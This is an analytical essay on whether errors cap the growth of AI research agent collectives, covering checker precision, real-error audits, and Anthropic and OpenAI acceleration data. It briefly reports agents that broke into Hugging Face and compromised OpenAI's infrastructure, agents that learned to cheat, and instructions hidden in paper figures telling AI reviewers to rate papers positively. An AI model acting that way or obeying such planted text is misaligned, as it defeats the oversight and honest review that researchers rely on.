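A checker that flags everything as an error has perfect recall, so recall means little without precision, the share of a checker's flags that are correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether flags were valid, but those flags came from Codex 5.5, the model with the highest recall when they set up that test. Their precision result therefore applies to Codex 5.5 and not to the model that found 99 percent of errors, whose precision could be higher or lower.

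*PROBE* (2026) shows that recall alone can be misleading. In one of its tests, a language model judged whether agents had broken rules, a different task from checking research. It caught 90 percent of the violations, but only 24 percent of the cases it flagged were violations. A judge that flagged every case would have done almost as well, since 20 percent of all cases were violations.

OpenAI designed its AI code reviewer to avoid false alarms first and find more bugs second. Its alignment blog gives the expected value of an alarm as

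P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is an amount saved or lost. If a correct alarm saves an hour, looking into any alarm takes ten minutes, and a false one wastes another five, alarms are worth raising only if at least 23 percent of them are correct.

When agents investigate the alarms, the work spent on false ones grows mostly in proportion to the number of results, because each result adds its own false alarms. When people investigate them, false alarms take up the time of a fixed staff and reduce the maximum number of results the collective can approve.

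Combining different kinds of check can reduce the number of wrong results that get through, but it also rejects more correct ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two ways of confirming that numbers in agents' papers came from the right experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 alone certified 91 correct numbers and 11 wrong ones. Requiring a simple matching program to agree as well reduced this to 51 correct numbers and one wrong one. A collective could accept the numbers that pass both checks and have another agent trace the rest.

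### Real errors

Planted errors are easier to study than real ones because experimenters know where the errors are. They may also be easier to find, since someone chose them from a list of known types. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers. The best model found 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

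That recall is not far below the roughly 30 percent that models from about the same time achieved on planted errors, although the papers came from different fields. Recall on real errors may therefore have risen a lot since then too. Recent audits of real papers can't confirm this, because nobody knows how many errors those papers contain, but they do give some idea of precision.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real. The organisers of an astrophysics audit used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 659 papers in detail and announced 872 major errors. But when Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, asked a computational astrophysicist to look at a few of them, many turned out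 to be the AI's own mistakes. The first alleged error was a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations, which the astrophysicist found perhaps generous but supported by the evidence.

Both samples are too small to give a rate, but the difference between them suggests that AI checkers are more precise when there is a definite standard of correctness. There is one for the steps of a proof, whereas deciding whether a simulation matches observations closely enough is partly a matter of judgement.

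Papers written by humans also contain errors. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an AI rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. It reported discrepancies in the article or its appendix for 3,460 of them. A discrepancy can be trivial, so this isn't an error rate, but the study does show that agents can rerun thousands of papers' analyses if the code is available. In AI research, papers citing nonexistent sources passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Fortune (2026).

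AI-written papers seem to be worse, though. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an Economist article about the 1,000 papers from Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project. An AI checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. For comparison, The Economist had a research-verification firm examine 100 papers from five top economics journals. The firm found 4,158 problems, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, and the human papers had already passed review at selective journals, so the true gap may be smaller.

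### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are cheap and give clear answers, but they cover only what their authors thought of. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four components of a computer chip and ran the usual tests on them. In 68 cases the tests exercised the bug and still passed. Formal checks confirmed that 41 of these bugs broke the specification. The tests' false-positive rate was therefore at least 7 percent, even though chip engineers test very thoroughly because mistakes are so expensive.

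The researchers found the 41 bugs by having a language model compare records of the passing tests with the written specification. They counted a bug as confirmed when a formally stated condition provably held for the original design and failed for the faulty one. This approach is promising for AI research too, because a language model can identify what the tests might be missing and a formal checker can determine whether the model is right. The approach wouldn't help if the specification itself were wrong.

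Authors can also try to manipulate a checker. Torres reports that a researcher found instructions hidden in the figures of published papers telling AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. Tests with planted errors measure how well models find honest mistakes, so they give little evidence of how well models would catch agents that have learned to cheat, as some did in Vaid's experiments.

### Choosing what to work on

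*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge which AI safety experiments are worth running. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements, and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had a strong preference. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with that preference in 77 percent of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

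With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. Even the best score is therefore weak evidence that any model can do this. In addition, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

Poor judgement does more harm as the number of proposals grows. If a collective compares 1,024 proposals in pairs, keeping the preferred one each time, the best proposal has to win ten rounds. A judge that is right in 77 percent of comparisons would pick it 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for a judge that is right in 60 percent and 0.1 percent for guessing. The best of a thousand proposals would probably stand out more than the better one in a typical TASTE pair, so the real chances are likely higher, but a good judge's relative advantage over a poor one still grows with every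 round.

AI judgement can be expensive as well as unreliable. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a group of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material, or about $300 per transcript, and was still unsure whether the analysis was right. The reviews in the 936-agent study were far cheaper, but each covered only one paper.

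### Where AI research fits

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking research by how much they can establish. Formal proof is at the top, followed by running code and by physical experiments. Human judgement, weak signals and the opinions of AI models are at the bottom. Ordinary AI research uses most of this range.

| Work in AI research | Main type of check | What it can miss |
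|---|---|---|
| Proving how many steps an algorithm needs | Formal proof | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Making training code faster without changing its output | Tests, sometimes formal proof | Cases that the tests don't cover |
| Reporting the result of an experiment | Comparing the paper with code and data | A faulty benchmark or scoring script |
| Finding a better training recipe | Repeated small training runs, then judgement | Gains that disappear in a larger model |
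| Choosing research directions, or deciding whether a model is deceptive | Judgement | Mistakes that all the judges share |

Few AI research projects consist of proofs, because no theorem guarantees that a new training recipe will produce a better model. Much of the daily work falls in the middle rows, where agents can check results by rerunning code. But choosing the question and deciding what the result means usually require judgement.

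Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems for autonomous research, mostly in computing, and found what they call a "verification gap". Although 83 percent of the systems came with public code, only 38 percent came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The same share had developers who reported any check that the ideas were new. Nine of the systems could use their own results to decide what to do next. In seven of those, the only check was to run something again, and the only system with outside validation predated language models. Ding and colleagues treat some of these rates as rough because a second reader didn't always classify the systems the same way.

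A company can easily close part of this gap by making its agents save every seed and record. Work that would otherwise be judged by opinion can then be checked against its data and code. The rest of the gap is harder to close. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) let agents run machine-learning experiments and do mathematical work, in one case for more than 20 hours without help. They call verification "only partially solved" and say that high certainty still requires rigorous review by a person.

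### How fast a collective could grow

The earlier model of a shared store of results gives a way to turn these trends into sizes. In that model, N candidates from one area yield correct findings in proportion to N^(1/α), and wrong entries in proportion to N times the checker's false-positive rate. If that rate falls by a factor of k, the collective can generate

k^(α/(α − 1))

times as many candidates without a larger share of its store being wrong.

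The share of planted errors in papers that the best checker missed fell from about 70 percent to 1 percent in eighteen months, or 17-fold per year. With α at 2, the tolerable number of candidates would grow about 290-fold per year. It would still grow 17-fold per year if α were so large that extra candidates brought almost nothing new. Money might set a tighter limit with α at 2, because a fixed budget bought only about 90 times as many checks after a year, and that figure is for checks that find only half of the errors. In either case, checking would improve much faster than the collective in *AI 2027* grows, from 200,000 agents to 300,000 in six months.

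This would change if there are errors that no available checker can find. Suppose checkers can't find 5 percent of real errors and follow the measured trend on the rest. The overall false-positive rate then falls 12-fold, from about 72 percent to 6 percent, instead of 70-fold. Finding all the remaining detectable errors would reduce it only to 5 percent. With α at 2, that reduction would let the number of candidates rise by just 40 percent more before the store became less accurate, unless the agents moved on to a new area or found a new kind of check. It would therefore be more useful to estimate how many real errors the best checkers never find than to measure recall on planted errors more precisely.

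Logical errors don't limit the size of a collective that writes formal proofs. It can grow as fast as it can pay for computing power, provided that people or trusted agents can vet the statements that matter. They would have more to read if the collective proved more theorems, but not if its proofs got longer.

TASTE shows how good the best model's judgement was in August 2026 but not how fast models' judgement is improving, so we can't yet project how fast the tolerable size could grow. If experts have to choose the projects, their time limits how many the collective can start. Letting models choose removes that limit, but they will often pick the wrong projects. The main way around this is to test many proposals on small models and keep those that work. This reduces the need for good judgement but takes more computing power, and what works in a small model may not work in a large one.

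## What AI companies' research records show

A fast takeoff would have to speed up the research that AI companies do, so their records are the most direct place to look for a limit. If accumulating errors already held this research back, agents might do more and more work while progress barely changed. At Anthropic, the amount of work that agents do has grown much faster than the pace of progress. But the gap has several possible causes, and no one has published a figure for how much of it comes from errors.

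### Inputs and outcomes at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing how much of its code Claude writes and how much code each engineer contributes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds an estimate, based on ratings by the company's own models, of how much research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The figures on speed come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

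| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude | September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | July to September 2026 | Over 45 times |
| AI research and development led by Claude | August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| Employees' estimate of their own speedup from AI | October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Pace of model improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 | About 2 times |

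Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI Builds Itself*, which shares its title with the blog post discussed earlier, put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the October filing counted code the same way, output per engineer then rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

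Employees' estimates rose more slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a poll of 130 research staff whose median estimate was about four times as much output. The figure of 12 comes from informal emoji polls of staff on Slack in October, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

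### How METR estimated the pace

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't test Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

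That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Most of the team settled on about two, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

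Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Errors could still limit how many agents Anthropic can use effectively, even if the acceleration lasts. In that case, the pace of progress would rise until the company reached the limit and then stay level. METR's main analysis fits one rate to the whole period after October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising as Anthropic used more agents.

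METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

### What Anthropic redacted

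Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

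The details about bottlenecks matter most for the error argument. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, Anthropic isn't close to any limit on acceleration, including one caused by errors. But outsiders can't see which bottlenecks METR considered, or whether it looked at bugs and failed experiments. The public version also gives no separate figures for the stages of building a model, which might have shown where agents' work gets stuck.

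### How 45 could become 2 without any errors

The steps between writing code and improving a model could account for most of the gap between 45 and 2, so the gap isn't necessarily evidence of enormous waste. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through those steps backwards. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies find better algorithms and use more training compute. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if algorithms supplied half of all progress and compute's contribution stays the same, algorithms have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total.

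Finding better algorithms depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments follows its old trend, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiple of labour needed may now be about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported.

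Cotra means that researchers get as much done as if they did everything ten times faster, not that each has become a team of ten. If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.4, Anthropic would need about 316 times as many researchers to get the same effect by hiring.

The calculation can also start from the amount of code. Suppose that code and the rest of a researcher's work matter equally, and that only the amount of code increases. A researcher with 45 times as much code is then √45, or 6.7, times as productive, and algorithms improve √6.7, or 2.6, times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, models improve 1.8 times as fast overall, which is close to METR's estimate.

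The next table repeats this calculation with some of the code made worthless by errors. The assumptions are still invented.

| Code made worthless by errors | Useful code, compared with 2024 | Researcher productivity | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 40% | 27 times | 5.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 85% | 6.8 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

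Every row falls within the range that would not have surprised METR, so the public data would look much the same whether errors ruined none of the code or most of it. Small changes in the other assumptions affect the result as much as errors do. For example, if we use the second-quarter figure of eight times the code, the calculation gives 1.3 even with no errors.

### Compute, review and timing

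Agents also write code that adds little to research and may not improve the next model, even if it works perfectly. They may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and people ask them for charts and small tools that nobody would have written by hand.

Scarce computing power could explain another part of the gap. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But each experiment still needs chips. Scientists in other fields seem to have a similar problem. In a study by Google and MIT, scientists who use AI save about seven hours a week, but nearly half report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This suggests that they produce hypotheses faster than they can test them, which would create a backlog even if every hypothesis were sensible.

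Compute may also have done some of the work that METR credits to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

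labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A company would need 5.3 times the labour to make software progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute, but only 2.5 times the labour if its compute for experiments also rose 2.5-fold. Allowing for such a rise in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 percent of the acceleration. If so, agents achieved less with all their code than Cotra's calculation implies. Losses from errors may therefore be larger, but so may any other kind of loss.

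Human review can also limit the pace when a fixed staff has to approve everything. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to read 45 times as much. Either agents now do much of the reviewing, which would make correlated errors more likely, or people read a far smaller share of the code than they used to, which would let more errors of every kind through.

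Timing explains part of the gap. METR's figure is an average over a year, while the 45-fold figure covers only July to September. Some of the code from those months went into models that Anthropic hadn't finished by October, so its effect on progress would appear later.

All these causes make code grow more than progress. Separating them would require changing one while holding the others steady, but Anthropic changed its models, number of agents, staff and computing power in the same year. Errors can also be recorded under the other categories. A buggy experiment appears as computing power used, and a bug that an engineer catches appears as review time.

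### Three agent-workdays per researcher at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives a more detailed account of how the company's researchers use agents. It announces that OpenAI has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

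Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In an organisation of 1,000 people, that would be about 1,000 agents running around the clock. *AI 2027* describes a scenario with 200,000 copies at one company, so even an error-free record at OpenAI's scale would be weak evidence about errors in a collective of that size.

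AI use also varies a lot between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI per day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Comparing the work of heavy and light users might show whether errors take up a larger share of the work when one person runs many agents, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

The account sorts research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but still very little high-level planning. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So when an agent's result is wrong,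 a person usually has a chance to reject it before it affects the direction of research. That protection would weaken if agents took over those decisions.

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at what researchers asked them to do. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI defined by how long a person would need for the task. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to step in at least once.

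These success rates probably miss the mistakes that matter most for the error argument. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If nobody notices that an agent's plausible result is wrong, the classifier may count it as a success or drop it from the data. The faulty scoring script in the invented collective would have counted as a success, since the agent tested it and got the right score.

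Some other evidence in the account suggests that bugs haven't overwhelmed the staff. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. Attendance at several teams' help sessions has also fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. If agents were filling the shared code with bugs, requests for help might have risen. But researchers can now ask an agent about such problems, so the number of bugs could have grown without more people asking each other for help.

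OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Available compute had grown considerably too, so agents may not account for all of the increase. The count includes experiments that failed or tested the wrong thing.

### When agents shut down part of the research

OpenAI's account includes one clear case of agents slowing research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks.

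The agents' misbehaviour caused this loss, not wrong results that other agents had built on, but it shows how losses can take a growing share of a collective's work as the collective gets larger. Suppose every 1,000 agents cause one shutdown per year of running time, and each shutdown stops all agents for two weeks. A collective of 1,000 agents then loses 4 percent of its work. A collective of 10,000 loses 28 percent, because it has more shutdowns and each stops ten times as many agents. With 100,000 agents the loss is 79 percent, and no collective, however large, can do more work than 26,000 agents would do without shutdowns.

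Errors in shared code could have the same effect if each one stopped everyone's work until someone fixed it. A company can avoid this by stopping only the part with the fault, or by making each agent less likely to cause a fault. OpenAI did some of both when it let other research continue and restored the service with stricter controls.

Moving chips to other work also reduced the disruption. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run the Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers may have valued these replacement experiments less than the original ones.

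### The missing figures and who gains from the others

OpenAI lists catching bugs as one of the steps that progress depends on, but it doesn't report how much time people spend reviewing agents' work, how much of the agents' code they later revert, what share of experiments fail, or how many bugs come from agents. Anthropic proposes measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these three measures is an error rate, although a company that tracks every code contribution could probably calculate how many it later reverses.

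The published figures also serve the companies' interests, though not always the same ones. Anthropic gave its highest numbers in a filing for investors, who would welcome signs that its product makes engineers more productive. Large figures also support the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI is speeding up its own development and that the industry should slow down.

Anthropic had a reason to report a speedup below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. Its public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than two. A private version, which METR read, was less certain and called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that models from mid-July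 might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

OpenAI sells the coding agent whose success it reports, and it announced the research intern in the month it had targeted a year earlier. But it also disclosed the July shutdown and how often people had to step in, neither of which helps it sell agents.

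METR is more independent and took no payment from Anthropic. But it received free use of Claude for the work, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Both companies sell coding agents, so they have little commercial reason to publish how often those agents are wrong. The lack of figures on reverted code and failed experiments is therefore not evidence that either is rare.
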